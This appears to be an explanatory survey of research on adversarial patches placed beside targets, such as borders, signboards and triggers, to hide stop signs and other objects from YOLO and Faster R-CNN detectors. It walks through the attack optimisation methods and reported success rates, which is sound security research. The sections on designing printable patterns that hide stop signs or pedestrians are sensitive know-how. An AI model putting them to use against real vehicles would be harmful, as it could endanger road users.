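# Adversarial patches, borders and signs placed beside an object to fool object detectors

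## What does it mean to attack a detector without touching the target?

An object detector is a computer-vision model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class label, such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, drones and surveillance systems use these models. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a detector err when the pattern is in view. In most early experiments, researchers attached the patch to the target, the object whose detection they wanted to change. For example, they covered a stop sign with an altered poster or put stickers on its face. Some later attacks use an external patch, which the attacker places beside the stop sign or elsewhere in the camera's view. The detector then misses the sign, even though the sign itself is unaltered and any driver can still read it.

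An early paper on the idea is *Attacking Object Detectors Without Changing the Target Object* (2019), by Huang, Kong and Lam. *Designing adversarial signals against three deep learning and non-deep learning methods* (Huang, 2021) describes two additions to the scene, a patterned border around the target's outline and a signboard below it. Huang objected that earlier methods all modified pixels inside the target, and so either failed in the physical world or distorted the target badly.

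### How a detector arrives at a box

Two designs dominate the experiments. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, introduced YOLO, a one-stage detector: a single neural network runs once over the whole image and outputs all the boxes together. The first version divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell predicts two boxes, which makes 98 per image, and the cell that contains the centre of an object is responsible for detecting it. Every box carries a confidence value, and every cell carries a probability for each class on the assumption that it holds an object. The final score multiplies them:

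score = Pr(class | object) × Pr(object) × IoU

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area shared by the predicted box and the true box, divided by their combined area, counting the overlap once. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 where the boxes do not overlap. A new image has no true box to compare with, so the network learns in training to predict the product of the last two terms as one number. YOLO v2, a later version, predicts five boxes for each of its 19 by 19 cells, or 1,805 boxes in total.

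*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector of the same name that works in two stages. First, a region proposal network evaluates nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, at each position on a grid of image features. It scores each box for "objectness", the likelihood that the box contains an object of any kind, and adjusts its edges. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels yields about 20,000 reference boxes. After pruning, a few hundred go on to the second stage, which classifies the contents of each box and refines its edges again. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists Faster R-CNN as a leading choice where accuracy matters most.

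Both designs then filter their output. The confidence threshold discards every box whose score falls below a set value. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting the boxes that overlap it by more than a set IoU, and repeating with the best box that remains.

Suppose three overlapping boxes on one stop sign score 0.92, 0.81 and 0.55, and the threshold is 0.5. All three pass, but non-maximum suppression keeps only the highest-scoring box, so the detector reports one stop sign. If an attacker lowers only the first score, to 0.30, the threshold discards that box. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the box at 0.81, and the detector still reports the sign. To hide it, the attacker must bring all three scores under 0.5. An image classifier is easier to fool because it gives a single label to the whole picture.

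Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, dealt with this by minimising the largest stop-sign score in any box of any cell. In the example, their method would lower the 0.92 score until it fell below 0.81, then lower whichever score was highest, and so on. They also note that as a car approaches, the sign changes size and moves across the grid, so detecting it depends on different cells and network weights, and a pattern has to work on all of them.

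The choice of threshold also affects how effective an attack appears. With a threshold of 0.85, lowering only the first box's score would have hidden the sign. Published experiments have used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8.

### Measures of success

For video, researchers usually count frames. The detection rate is the share of frames in which the detector reports the target, and the attack success rate is the share in which the attacker gets the intended result. In a hiding attack, which aims to make the detector miss an object that is present, the two add up to 100%. Researchers need to compare either figure with results for a clean target, because detectors also miss many unaltered signs.

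Mean average precision (mAP) measures a detector's performance over a whole set of images. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported boxes that are correct. A box commonly counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. With a lower confidence threshold, the detector finds more objects but also reports more false ones. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class, and mAP is its average over all classes. mAP suits attacks that disturb everything in view, but it may barely change when an attack hides one stop sign from the detector in a street full of cars and pedestrians.

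### The dispute over altered stop signs

The first physical tests suggested that detectors were hard to fool. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, altered photographs of stop signs so that YOLO would detect nothing in them, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. Their iterative method, which changes the pixels in 20 small steps, reduced the detection rate on the digital images to zero. From 0.5 metres, YOLO found 29% of the altered prints and 65% of the clean ones. From 1.5 metres, it found 27% and 28%. The researchers concluded that distance destroys the pattern because the camera loses its fine detail. The result at 1.5 metres is weak evidence for this, though, because YOLO missed most of the clean prints too, which left the attack little room to lower the rate.

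Evtimov and colleagues had made posters and stickers that caused image classifiers to misread real stop signs. In October 2017 Lu, Sibai and colleagues, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on that group's own pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as genuine ones. Lu and colleagues suggested that cropping explains the difference. The classifiers had received the sign already cut out and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to place its own box around the sign and never does so exactly, so a pattern must work at many positions and scales inside the box.

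They also noted that YOLO uses pixels outside a box when it labels that box, which is the influence an external patch depends on. They had seen a hint of this in July, when YOLO's detection rate fell from 30% to 11% after they cropped clean photographs to the edges of the sign. They inferred that the background supplies useful information, but cropping also changes how large the sign appears in the frame, so the drop cannot be attributed to the background alone.

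Evtimov and colleagues had designed their signs to fool classifiers, so the October result showed that the signs did not transfer, meaning that they did not fool a model other than the one they were designed for. It did not show that a pattern designed against a detector would fail, and the authors did not claim that it did. By December the group that reported the October result had published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), with a stop sign that Faster R-CNN missed. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) objected in *ShapeShifter* that the alteration was very large and that the background made the sign hard even for people to see.

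### Patterns that survive the camera

ShapeShifter's answer to changing distance was expectation over transformation, a technique that earlier researchers had developed for classifiers. At each step a program pastes the current pattern onto a random background at a random size, angle and position. It runs the detector on the result and adjusts the pattern to reduce the average error from the attacker's point of view. In simplified notation, the program looks for the pattern δ that minimises

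E[ L(F(paste(x, δ, t)), y) ] + c · ‖δ − s‖²

where x is a random background, t a random transformation, F the detector, y the output that the attacker wants, and L the distance between the two outputs. The last term penalises departures from an ordinary stop sign s. A small c gives a stronger pattern that is also easier to notice.

The problem of the three boxes is multiplied in Faster R-CNN because several proposals of different sizes cover one sign. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over all the proposals. Pruning the proposals blocks the gradients that the optimisation needs, so at each step they ran the first stage, held the surviving proposals fixed and attacked the second stage. They changed only the red area of the sign and left the white letters intact.

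Indoors, they photographed the printed signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle. A sign designed to pass for a person was labelled as one in 87% of them. In a drive-by test of 405 frames, Faster R-CNN labelled the sign a person in 190, detected nothing there in 214 and recognised a stop sign in one. It detected an unaltered stop sign beside it in every frame, and this control makes the result much easier to trust than a success rate alone. At 60 degrees, however, all three of their strongest designs failed. They attributed this to a distortion they had not simulated, and the technique makes a sign robust only to the conditions that the attacker includes in the simulation.

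Eykholt and colleagues used a similar method for hiding objects. Their first patterns stopped working as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image, so they added random placement and rotation to the training. They also added two penalties to help the patterns survive being printed and photographed. The printability penalty sums the distance from each colour in the pattern to the nearest colour a printer can produce. The smoothness penalty, called total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours broad patches of colour over fine speckle. Without it, the patterns came out pixelated and lost their effect at a distance. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' 2017 finding that a coarser pattern worked better from 1.5 metres than from 0.5.

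The tests covered two attacks, a full-size poster laid over a stop sign and a pair of rectangular stickers. Filming began 30 feet away and continued until the sign left the view. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
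| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The question in 2017 was whether a printed pattern could hide a stop sign from a standard detector over a range of distances, and these figures showed that it could. They are less reliable as measurements, because the results include no clean sign filmed under the same conditions and the Faster R-CNN software had a default threshold of 0.8, at which a sign scored at 0.7 counts as missed. Even outdoors, YOLO v2 found the sign with the poster in 59 of 215 frames. These were also general-purpose detectors for which "stop sign" was one of 80 classes, a limitation that *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) notes in much of the early work. The percentages do not describe current models.

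### What the attacker needed

Both 2018 groups designed their patterns with white-box access, so they knew the model's structure and parameters and could calculate how changing any pixel would alter its output. An attacker with black-box access must work from the outputs alone, or design the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. The Faster R-CNN rows in the table test this kind of transfer, because Eykholt and colleagues computed the patterns on YOLO v2. ShapeShifter generally transferred poorly. When Chen and colleagues showed other detectors the sign designed without a specific wrong label as its goal, six models still found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs and a seventh found it in 12. The "person" sign was more effective against a few of them.

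The attacker also needed to reach the sign itself and left visible traces on it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that such an attack takes far more effort and expertise than putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down, and that a self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway. The objection also applies to external patches, since someone who can plant a signboard beside a stop sign can usually reach the stop sign too. But an external patch leaves the target intact and legible, so a person who inspects the target finds nothing wrong. How much this helps the attacker depends on how odd the patch looks and whether it works as well as a pattern on the target.

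### Sorting external patches by position and aim

An external patch may touch the target's outline, as a border does, stand beside the target without touching it, like the signboard, or sit far away in the image. Huang, Wang and colleagues studied the distant case in *New Threats against Object Detector with Non-local Block*, which covers detectors with network layers that let every position in the image draw on features from all the others. The further the patch is from the target, the more the attack relies on the detector's use of context. In all three positions, the attacker gives up the most direct means of influence, which is changing the target's own pixels. Expectation over transformation still applies, but the program must now simulate a scene in which the target stays as it is and only the pattern near it changes.

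Attacks also differ in the attacker's aim. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) separates hiding attacks from appearing attacks, which make the detector report an object that is absent, and tests both on YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. An appearing attack has no real object to leave untouched. The detector may mistake the pattern itself for an object, as when YOLO v2 took a 2018 sticker for a stop sign, or the pattern may cause a false detection elsewhere in the image. A border is mainly useful for hiding an object, while a distant patch can serve either aim.

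Some attacks change neither the target nor the scene around it. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues printed blurred oval shapes on transparent paper and stuck them on the camera's lens. In their laboratory tests, YOLOv5 failed to detect 42.27% of stop signs but still found nearly 80% of the objects in other classes. The attacker needs access to the lens, for instance through the supply chain. Because the pattern travels with the camera, it keeps the same size and place in every image, so it avoids the problems that changes of distance and angle caused in the 2017 experiments. The patch affects only one vehicle but can hide stop signs wherever that vehicle goes, whereas a signboard at a junction stays in one place and every passing camera sees it from a different distance and angle.

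## How can a border, a signboard or a small trigger hide one object?

A board mounted below a stop sign keeps the same size and position relative to that sign, however far away the camera is. Given a photograph with a box drawn around the stop sign, a program can therefore calculate where the board would appear and how large it would look. It then pastes the pattern into many such photographs:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · P

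Here x is the original photograph, P is the pattern after scaling and shifting, and M is a mask that is 1 at every pixel the pattern covers and 0 elsewhere. An on-target patch's mask covers part of the sign, but an external patch's mask is 0 over the whole sign, so the program cannot change any of the sign's own pixels. A border's mask is a ring around the sign's outline, and a signboard's mask is a block below the sign.

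Keeping the patch outside the object makes the attack harder. A sticker on a stop sign covers some of the evidence of the sign and adds misleading evidence, whereas an external patch can only add misleading evidence. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers*, say the biggest difficulty of attacking from outside is that the sign's features remain intact, so the network still responds to the sign.

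### The border and the signboard

Huang, Kong and Lam introduced the border in 2019. It sits as close to the target as an external patch can. Huang reports that it fooled detectors both digitally and physically but made the sign look weird to people, which led the group to a second algorithm. The same three researchers presented the signboard in *Adversarial Signboard against Object Detector*, also from 2019. According to Huang, the signboard also worked both digitally and physically.

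A board can give the attacker more surface to use than a border. Suppose a square sign is 75 cm wide and a border adds 7.5 cm on each side. The border's area is then 44% of the sign's, so a board as large as the sign has more than twice the border's area. The board's shape also leaves room for the broad patches of colour that survive filming best. When the sign is 50 pixels wide in the image, the border is only 5 pixels thick, while the board is 50 by 50 pixels. However, most of the board is further from the centre of the sign than the border is.

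Huang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that both the border and the signboard had to be very close to the target. They designed their long-range patch to avoid this restriction.

### Placing a trigger beside the sign

Lin and colleagues call their external patch a trigger. The border and the signboard preceded their work by five years, but they cite neither and say they were the first to attack detectors with a pattern that stays outside the object and moves with it. Their contribution is a detailed method for making such a pattern stronger.

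They wanted a universal trigger, meaning one pattern that works on every picture of a stop sign, so that the attacker does not need a new one for each picture. For each training photograph, a function C takes the box B around the sign and returns a nearby region that does not overlap the sign's surface. The program fits the trigger into that region. A point (u, v) on the trigger moves to

u′ = S_h · (u cos α − v sin α) + T_h

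v′ = S_v · (u sin α + v cos α) + T_v

The two S values stretch or shrink the trigger, α rotates it, and the two T values shift it. The region C(B) determines all five. Suppose an unrotated trigger is 100 pixels wide, and the region is 50 pixels wide with its left edge at column 300. Then S_h is 0.5 and T_h is 300, so the trigger's right edge is at column 350. In a photograph taken closer to the sign, the region might be 150 pixels wide, and S_h would be 1.5. Before pasting the trigger, the program also randomly varies its brightness, contrast and rotation and adds noise, following expectation over transformation.

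Ideally, the program would minimise the number of stop signs that the detector reports. That number changes only when a box crosses the confidence threshold, however, so most small changes to the trigger have no effect on it and the program cannot tell whether it is making progress. Lin and colleagues therefore minimise a score that changes smoothly:

L_det = E[ max (box confidence × class confidence) ]

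The maximum is over all boxes the detector labels as stop signs, and E is the average over the training photographs. Eykholt and colleagues' attack also lowered whichever score was highest.

### Feature Guidance

L_det is limited as a guide because it reflects only one box per photograph at each step. Feature Guidance adds a second objective that acts on the network before it produces any boxes.

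Lin and colleagues divide a detector into three parts. The backbone extracts features from the image. The neck combines them into several feature maps, which summarise areas of different sizes. The head then predicts boxes and classes from these maps. If the maps were the same as those for a street with no stop sign, the head would not detect one.

To find out what the maps should look like without the sign, the program covers the sign's box with a grey rectangle and runs this masked photograph, x_mask, through the backbone and neck. It then does the same with x′, the photograph that contains both the sign and the trigger, and measures the difference:

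L_FG = E[ ‖ f(x′) − f(x_mask) ‖₂ ]

Here f denotes the feature maps output by the neck, and the double bars denote the straight-line distance between the two sets of values. Adjusting the trigger to reduce L_FG makes the features of the visible sign more like those of the grey rectangle.

Too much weight on L_FG in this formula could also weaken the attack, a risk that Lin and colleagues do not discuss. The masked photograph has no trigger in it, so L_FG penalises any trace that the trigger leaves in the feature maps at its own position. But the trigger can influence the sign's features only by producing strong features of its own somewhere in the network.

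The complete objective is

L_all = L_det + λ_FG · L_FG + λ_tv · L_tv

where L_tv is the total variation penalty on rough patterns, and the two λ values set the weight of each extra term.

### Universal Auto-PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of computing adversarial patterns, repeats one simple update:

A ← clamp( A − η · sign(∇L_all), 0, 1 )

A is the trigger and η is the step size. The gradient, ∇L_all, shows whether increasing each colour value in the trigger would raise or lower the loss. PGD moves every value by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and the clamp keeps each value between black and full brightness. A step size of 8/255 moves each colour value by 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary digital image.

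A fixed step can overshoot a good solution. If the best value for a pixel is 3 levels away, a step of 8 goes past it, and the next step may overshoot in the other direction. Halving the step solves this, but halving it too early leaves the search stuck in a poor region. Auto-PGD, an earlier optimiser for attacks on single images, times the halving automatically. Lin and colleagues adapted it to universal triggers, where random changes in brightness and rotation make the loss fluctuate even when the trigger has barely changed.

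Their version, Universal Auto-PGD (UAPGD), divides training into blocks of several epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training photographs. For each block j it records the lowest loss, L_min,j, and the variance of the loss, V_j. It then compares the newest block with the blocks q just before it, and halves the step if both of these conditions hold for every one of them:

L_min,j ≥ L_min,q − ε₁

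V_j ≥ V_q − ε₂

The first condition means the best loss is no longer improving by more than a small amount, ε₁. The second means the loss still varies about as much as before. Together they suggest that the trigger is jumping back and forth around a solution. When UAPGD halves the step size, it also returns to the best trigger found so far.

For example, suppose the lowest losses in three consecutive blocks are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.39, with an allowance of 0.02. The first condition holds because 0.39 is not below 0.38 or 0.37, the earlier losses minus the allowance. If the variance is also steady, UAPGD halves the step. If the variance has fallen sharply, the search is already settling without a smaller step, so UAPGD leaves the step unchanged.

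### Results on photographs

Lin and colleagues used 1,100 photographs of stop signs from COCO, a public collection of everyday images, 600 to train the triggers and 500 to test them. They attacked two one-stage detectors, YOLOv3 (2018) and YOLOv5 (2020). For comparison, they included Adam, a general-purpose optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and an older patch method they call Dpatch2, which is designed to raise the detector's overall training loss. The table shows the share of test images in which the detector missed the stop sign, with each method at its best setting.

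| Method | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dpatch2, original objective | 24.0% | 6.7% |
| Dpatch2 with L_det | 35.8% | 32.0% |
| Adam | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| PGD | 62.2% | 51.0% |
| UAPGD | 64.8% | 52.6% |
| PGD with Feature Guidance | 62.6% | 56.4% |
| UAPGD with Feature Guidance | 66.6% | 58.6% |

The comparison doesn't include photographs without a trigger, so it doesn't show how many signs the detectors would have missed anyway. The Dpatch2 results give a rough upper limit, assuming that patch didn't help the detectors. YOLOv5 missed only 6.7% of the signs with Dpatch2 in view, so ordinary misses can explain only a small part of the 58.6%. For YOLOv3 the limit is higher, at 24%.

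The strongest triggers did almost as well on new photographs as on the training set, where their success rates were 69.3% for YOLOv3 and 62.7% for YOLOv5. Their effect evidently depends on something general about how these detectors recognise stop signs.

Lin and colleagues' two additions account for a modest part of the success. Plain PGD hid more than half of the signs from both detectors, and the full method hid 22 more out of 500 from YOLOv3 and 38 more from YOLOv5. The comparison slightly favours the full method, because Lin and colleagues tried it at six settings and PGD at two, and the table shows the best result for each.

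UAPGD helped more with the larger initial step. With a step of 16/255, it raised the success rate from 54.0% to 63.0% on YOLOv3 and from 44.6% to 52.6% on YOLOv5. With a step of 8/255, the rate rose 2.6 points on YOLOv3 and fell 0.6 points on YOLOv5. This pattern makes sense because UAPGD is designed to correct a step that is too large.

Feature Guidance was unreliable with ordinary PGD. Across twelve combinations of detector, step size and weight, it raised the success rate in six, lowered it in five and made no difference in one. With UAPGD it helped in ten of the twelve. Both exceptions came from YOLOv3 at a λ_FG of 1.0, the largest weight tested, possibly because too much weight on L_FG suppresses the trigger's own features. Lin and colleagues instead suggest that the extra term makes a universal trigger harder to optimise and so needs careful tuning.

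They also optimised separate triggers for individual photographs, with 500 steps for each. In the examples they present, Feature Guidance lowered the detector's confidence sooner and helped with some photographs that had been hard to attack. Separate triggers are impractical on a road, where one printed pattern has to work in every frame, but these tests suggest that the guidance itself is sound and that the difficulty comes from combining it with a universal pattern.

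### Results in a simulator and on printed signs

Lin and colleagues could not directly use the trigger trained on COCO photographs in Carla, a driving simulator, because Carla's images look too different. They trained new triggers on 242 images from the simulator. An attacker may likewise need images that resemble those the victim's camera will capture.

The researchers placed each trigger under a stop sign and drove a simulated car towards it for nine seconds, with YOLOv3 as the detector. Without a trigger, YOLOv3 recognised the sign throughout. It missed the sign 36.7% of the time with the PGD trigger, 45.6% with UAPGD, 46.7% with PGD and Feature Guidance, and 58.9% (about 5.3 seconds) with the full method. The researchers sampled about 90 frames from the video, so the two middle results differ by a single frame. The lowest and highest results differ by about 20 frames, but these all come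 from one approach to one sign, and neighbouring frames look nearly alike, so a second drive could give noticeably different numbers.

With the full method, the detector missed the sign mostly in the last five seconds, when the car was closest. The timing of the misses matters as well as their duration, because a driving system has less time to find the sign after a miss near the junction than after one farther away.

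Lin and colleagues printed the triggers, posted them under a stop sign and filmed with an on-board camera. They report how the detector's confidence changed with distance and angle, but they did not count the frames in which it missed the sign. The attack was unstable from far away, because the trigger took up very little of the image, and became steadier as the camera approached. The detector gave the sign a very low confidence score from directly in front, but the trigger stopped working at about 50 degrees to either side. Chen and colleagues' altered stop signs had a similar limit at 60 degrees. The limit in Lin and colleagues' test may come from their placement formula, which can squeeze and rotate the trigger but cannot make its nearer edge look larger than its farther one, as a slanted view does.

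The trigger from plain PGD worked poorly in print because its pattern was too rough. Lin and colleagues credit the smaller late steps of UAPGD with producing smoother triggers. The PGD print also serves as a partial control for whether any unfamiliar board below the stop sign would distract the detector. Testing the stop sign with nothing below it cannot answer that question. The PGD print had a weaker effect in the same position, which suggests that the details of the pattern matter. A plain board or one with a random pattern would have tested this more directly.

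Lin and colleagues conclude that their attack can make an autonomous driving system ignore a stop sign. However, they tested only the detector, and a complete system may combine the detector's output over many frames before deciding whether to stop.

### Comparing the three designs

Lin and colleagues placed the trigger below the sign, both in the simulator and in print, which makes it much like the signboard. Huang's group designed the signboard to look like an ordinary object, whereas Lin and colleagues rely mainly on the trigger's position to keep it inconspicuous, and their objective has no term to make it resemble a real sign.

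If a board has a higher success rate than a border, the reason could be its larger area rather than its position. Huang and colleagues expect a larger patch to succeed more often. For their long-range attack, they limited the patch to 1.5 times the width and height of the stop sign, in keeping with the size of real traffic signs. A patch of that size has 2.25 times the area of the sign's box, about five times the area of the border in the example above.

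The main results for the trigger depend on white-box access, because PGD needs gradients and Feature Guidance also needs the network's internal feature maps. Lin and colleagues also ran black-box tests, using triggers computed on a substitute model. In *Blind object detectors via transferable background adversarial attack*, Lian, Mei and colleagues explicitly aim for transfer and also avoid altering the target.

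Lin and colleagues report success rates as percentages, while Huang, in summarising the thesis, reports only that the border and the signboard effectively fooled their target detectors. These accounts are not enough to rank the three positions. The choice of detector alone can change the result considerably. On the same photographs, Dpatch2 made YOLOv3 miss more than three times as many signs as it made YOLOv5 miss. A fair test would use the same detector, photographs and pattern area for all three positions, and would count the signs that the detector misses with no pattern in view.

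## Can one patch hide everything in view?

A border or signboard hides one stop sign and has to stay with it. A more ambitious attacker would place a single patch in the scene to make the detector miss every object in the picture, regardless of type or position. The program that designs such a patch has to disrupt all of the detector's predictions at once instead of targeting the score of one class.

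### DPatch

Liu, Yang and colleagues, in *DPATCH*, made an early attempt in 2018. They began with a patch that researchers at Google had designed to make image classifiers report a toaster. It had no effect on Faster R-CNN, which went on labelling the other objects in the picture correctly, because one very toaster-like pattern cannot decide the label of every box. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their patch against class labels and box positions together, with two versions of the objective:

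untargeted: choose P to maximise E[ L(A(x, s, P); y, B) ]

targeted: choose P to minimise E[ L(A(x, s, P); y_t, B_t) ]

A(x, s, P) is the photograph x with the patch P pasted at position s. L is the detector's training loss, which adds errors in the class label to errors in the box. The true labels and boxes are y and B, and the false ones the attacker wants are y_t and B_t. In the targeted version, y_t is a class such as "tv" and B_t is the outline of the patch. The program treats the picture as if its only object were a television in the top left corner, and adjusts the patch until the detector's output comes close to that. The first formula refers to the true labels, but Liu and colleagues describe the untargeted version as also using the patch's box as the correct answer, with a class label of 0.

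The patches were tested on Pascal VOC 2007, a public set of photographs with 20 labelled classes. An untargeted patch of 40 by 40 pixels cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1% to 2.9%, and a patch of 20 by 20 pixels targeting the "tv" class cut it to 0.98%. YOLO's reported mAP fell from 65.7% to zero with the untargeted patch and to 1.85% with a targeted one. The zero must be an error, because the reported figures for the individual classes average 3.4%.

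The choice of false class made a large difference. A "cow" patch left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 0.38%, but a "bike" patch left 24.7% and a "boat" patch 33.5%. Size mattered much less in these tests. "Cow" patches 20, 40 and 80 pixels wide left mAPs of 0.38%, 0.36% and 0.29%, but the smallest had already brought mAP close to zero, so larger ones could lower it little further. Patches also transferred between detectors, and one trained on YOLO reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.7%. Transfer between datasets was weaker. A patch trained on COCO photographs left the two detectors with mAPs of 28.0% and 24.3%.

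Liu and colleagues concluded that position does not matter, because a "bike" patch trained in the corner and another trained at random positions left almost the same mAP, 25.1% and 25.5%. But they don't report testing the corner patch anywhere else.

All of these tests were digital, and the patches could not have been printed. Lee and Kolter (2019) point out in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that the DPatch program never limited its colour values to the range between black and full brightness, so it could use a red that no printer can produce.

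### How mAP can fall while the detector still finds the objects

Liu and colleagues explain their results by the position of the candidate boxes. Without a patch, the boxes spread over the whole picture, but they gathered in the corner when a patch was placed there. Extra boxes on the patch do not necessarily remove the boxes elsewhere, however, and mAP can fall whether or not those boxes disappear.

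Suppose 100 photographs each contain one television, which the detector finds with a score of 0.90. A patch then makes the detector report a false television in every photograph, with a score of 0.99. Average precision ranks all the boxes by score, so the 100 false ones come first. The detector still finds every real television, but the average precision for televisions drops from 100% to about 31%, or to 50% with the smoothing that many benchmarks apply to the precision-recall curve.

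In this example, the damage is limited to one class, so with 20 classes it lowers mAP by at most 3.5 points. The collapse Liu and colleagues measured affects nearly every class. It must involve either missed objects or false boxes in many classes, and mAP does not distinguish between the two.

Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch's objective is too easy to satisfy. The loss falls when the detector reports the patch, and in YOLO one grid cell is responsible for that detection. Once that cell reports the patch, the loss is already low. Other objects that are still detected add little to it, because they are penalized only through their objectness scores. In Lee and Kolter's own runs, the detector often reported the patch with high confidence and still detected everything else.

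### Maximising the detector's loss

Lee and Kolter's remedy was to stop telling the detector what to see and simply make it wrong about the real objects. The two updates show the change:

DPatch: δ ← δ − α · ∇J(F(A(δ, x, t)), ŷ)

Lee and Kolter: δ ← clamp( δ + α · sign(∇J(F(A(δ, x, t)), y)), 0, 1 )

Here δ is the patch, t a random transformation, F the detector, J its training loss and α the step size. DPatch lowers the loss for the false answer ŷ, the patch's own box, whereas Lee and Kolter raise it for the true answer y. Every cell that contains the centre of a real object contributes to Lee and Kolter's loss, which rises most when the detector misses all the objects. Lin and colleagues later used the same PGD update, with the sign reversed, for their trigger.

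They attacked YOLOv3 with COCO photographs of 416 by 416 pixels. At each iteration they pasted the patch at a random position and scaled it to between 80 and 120 pixels wide, so that it covered between 3.7% and 8.3% of the image. They also tilted it by up to 5 degrees, rotated it by up to 10 degrees and multiplied its brightness by between 0.4 and 1.6. Training ran for 300,000 iterations, and they kept the best of five attempts from different random starting patterns. To compare their objective with DPatch under DPatch's original conditions, they also ran both methods without the colour limit, using a 120-pixel patch fixed in the top left corner. The table gives mAP in percent at three confidence thresholds.

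| Patch | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 50.3 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, colours limited | 39.6 | 34.7 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter, colours limited | 13.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| DPatch, no colour limit | 9.2 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Lee and Kolter, no colour limit | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

DPatch lost most of its strength when its colours were limited, and Lee and Kolter found it only marginally better than a random image. Their own patch remained strong under the same conditions. The colour limit cannot explain the whole gap between the upper and lower rows, because the patches without that limit also had a fixed size and position.

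Their patch developed zebra stripes, and zebras had the lowest average precision of any class at the 0.001 threshold, 1.27%. This would be expected if the detector sometimes classified the patch as a zebra, as in the television example. Candidate boxes also gathered on the patch, as they had with DPatch. The new objective probably both attracts boxes to the patch and suppresses them elsewhere.

### What the threshold does to the result

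Raising the confidence threshold lowers mAP even without a patch, because it removes correct boxes that have low confidence. A patch leaves many more boxes with low confidence. If it lowers a correct box's confidence from 0.90 to 0.30, that box is removed at a threshold of 0.5 but still counts towards mAP at a threshold of 0.1. The 0.001 threshold therefore tests whether the patch has removed nearly every trace of the objects, while 0.5, this software's default for real-time detection, is closer to what a user would see.

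Whether the patch appears to do more damage at a low or high threshold depends on how the loss is measured. Lee and Kolter's printable patch lowers YOLOv3's mAP by 41.6 points at a threshold of 0.001, from 55.4% to 13.8%, and by 33.7 points at 0.5, from 40.9% to 7.2%. As a share of the clean score, the loss is 75% at 0.001 and 82% at 0.5. Their conclusion that YOLOv3 drops from 55.4% to single digits does not hold at any single threshold for the printable patch in the full test, because the 55.4% is the clean score at 0.001 and the single-digit result is from 0.5.

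### The printed patch in front of a webcam

Lee and Kolter printed the patch on ordinary paper and tested it in natural light, with YOLOv3 running live on a webcam. The patch hid objects from the detector without touching them, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. It had less influence on objects farther away from it. When they placed it at the side of the view, they had to enlarge it to hide distant objects, and it failed against objects that the detector had found with high confidence. One likely reason is that each output of the network depends mainly on a limited part of the image, its effective receptive field.

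The demonstration shows that the effect can survive printing, which DPatch had not shown. Lee and Kolter give no frame counts, however, so its success rate can't be compared with the digital figures. They suggest that a sign on the pavement could hide pedestrians, cars and street signs from a self-driving car, but fooling a detector through an indoor webcam is much easier than fooling one in a moving vehicle.

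The digital test is also limited because the researchers placed the patch at random in each photograph. It sometimes covered part of an object, and even a blank square in the same place would have lowered mAP.

### Size, position and a blank patch for comparison

Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, addressed this by comparing each adversarial patch with a plain white one in the same place. Their measure of success for one photograph is

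success = max( 0, 1 − N_adv / N_white )

where N_adv and N_white are the numbers of objects detected with each patch. If the detector finds ten objects around the white patch and three around the adversarial one, the success is 0.7. They then average this over all photographs. Replacing white with another colour made no significant difference. Because the formula only counts boxes, a false detection on the patch looks the same as a real object that the patch failed to hide, which can make the attack appear weaker than it is.

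Like Lee and Kolter, they attacked YOLOv3 on COCO photographs with white-box access. YOLOv3's training loss has three parts, for the class, the box position and the objectness score. In preliminary tests the objectness part affected success most, so they trained the patch just to lower the objectness scores of all boxes, which doesn't require labelled photographs.

The researchers tried patches from 20 to 140 pixels wide. Those under 60 pixels never exceeded 50% success. At 100 pixels, or 5.78% of the image, success passed 90%, and larger patches added little. These figures come from only eight photographs taken under what the researchers call ideal conditions, so they indicate a trend more than a reliable minimum size.

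Position had a much larger effect. A patch trained in the centre of the image reached 95% success in exactly that spot, but moving it by as little as one pixel reduced success to about 18%. The training had apparently fitted the pattern to its exact alignment with the network's grid, which no attacker could reproduce with a printed sheet. Training at random positions gave 72.1%. Starting the patch in the centre and moving it within a window that grew during training gave 68.3%.

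This suggests that Liu and colleagues' claim about location depends on how the patch is trained. A patch trained at all positions can work at any of them, though somewhat less strongly, while a patch trained at one fixed position may fail everywhere else.

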